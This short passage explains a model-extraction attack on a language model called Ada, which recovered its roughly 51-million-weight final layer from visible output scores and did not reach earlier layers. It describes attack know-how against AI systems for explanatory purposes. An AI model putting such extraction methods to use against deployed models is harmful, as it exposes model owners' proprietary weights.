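With about 50,000 tokens, Ada's last layer has about 51 million weights, so the attack extracted a real but partial copy of the model. The method works only because the last layer produces the visible scores directly, through a single multiplication. It does not reach the earlier layers, which do most of the model's computation and include steps that are not simple multiplications.
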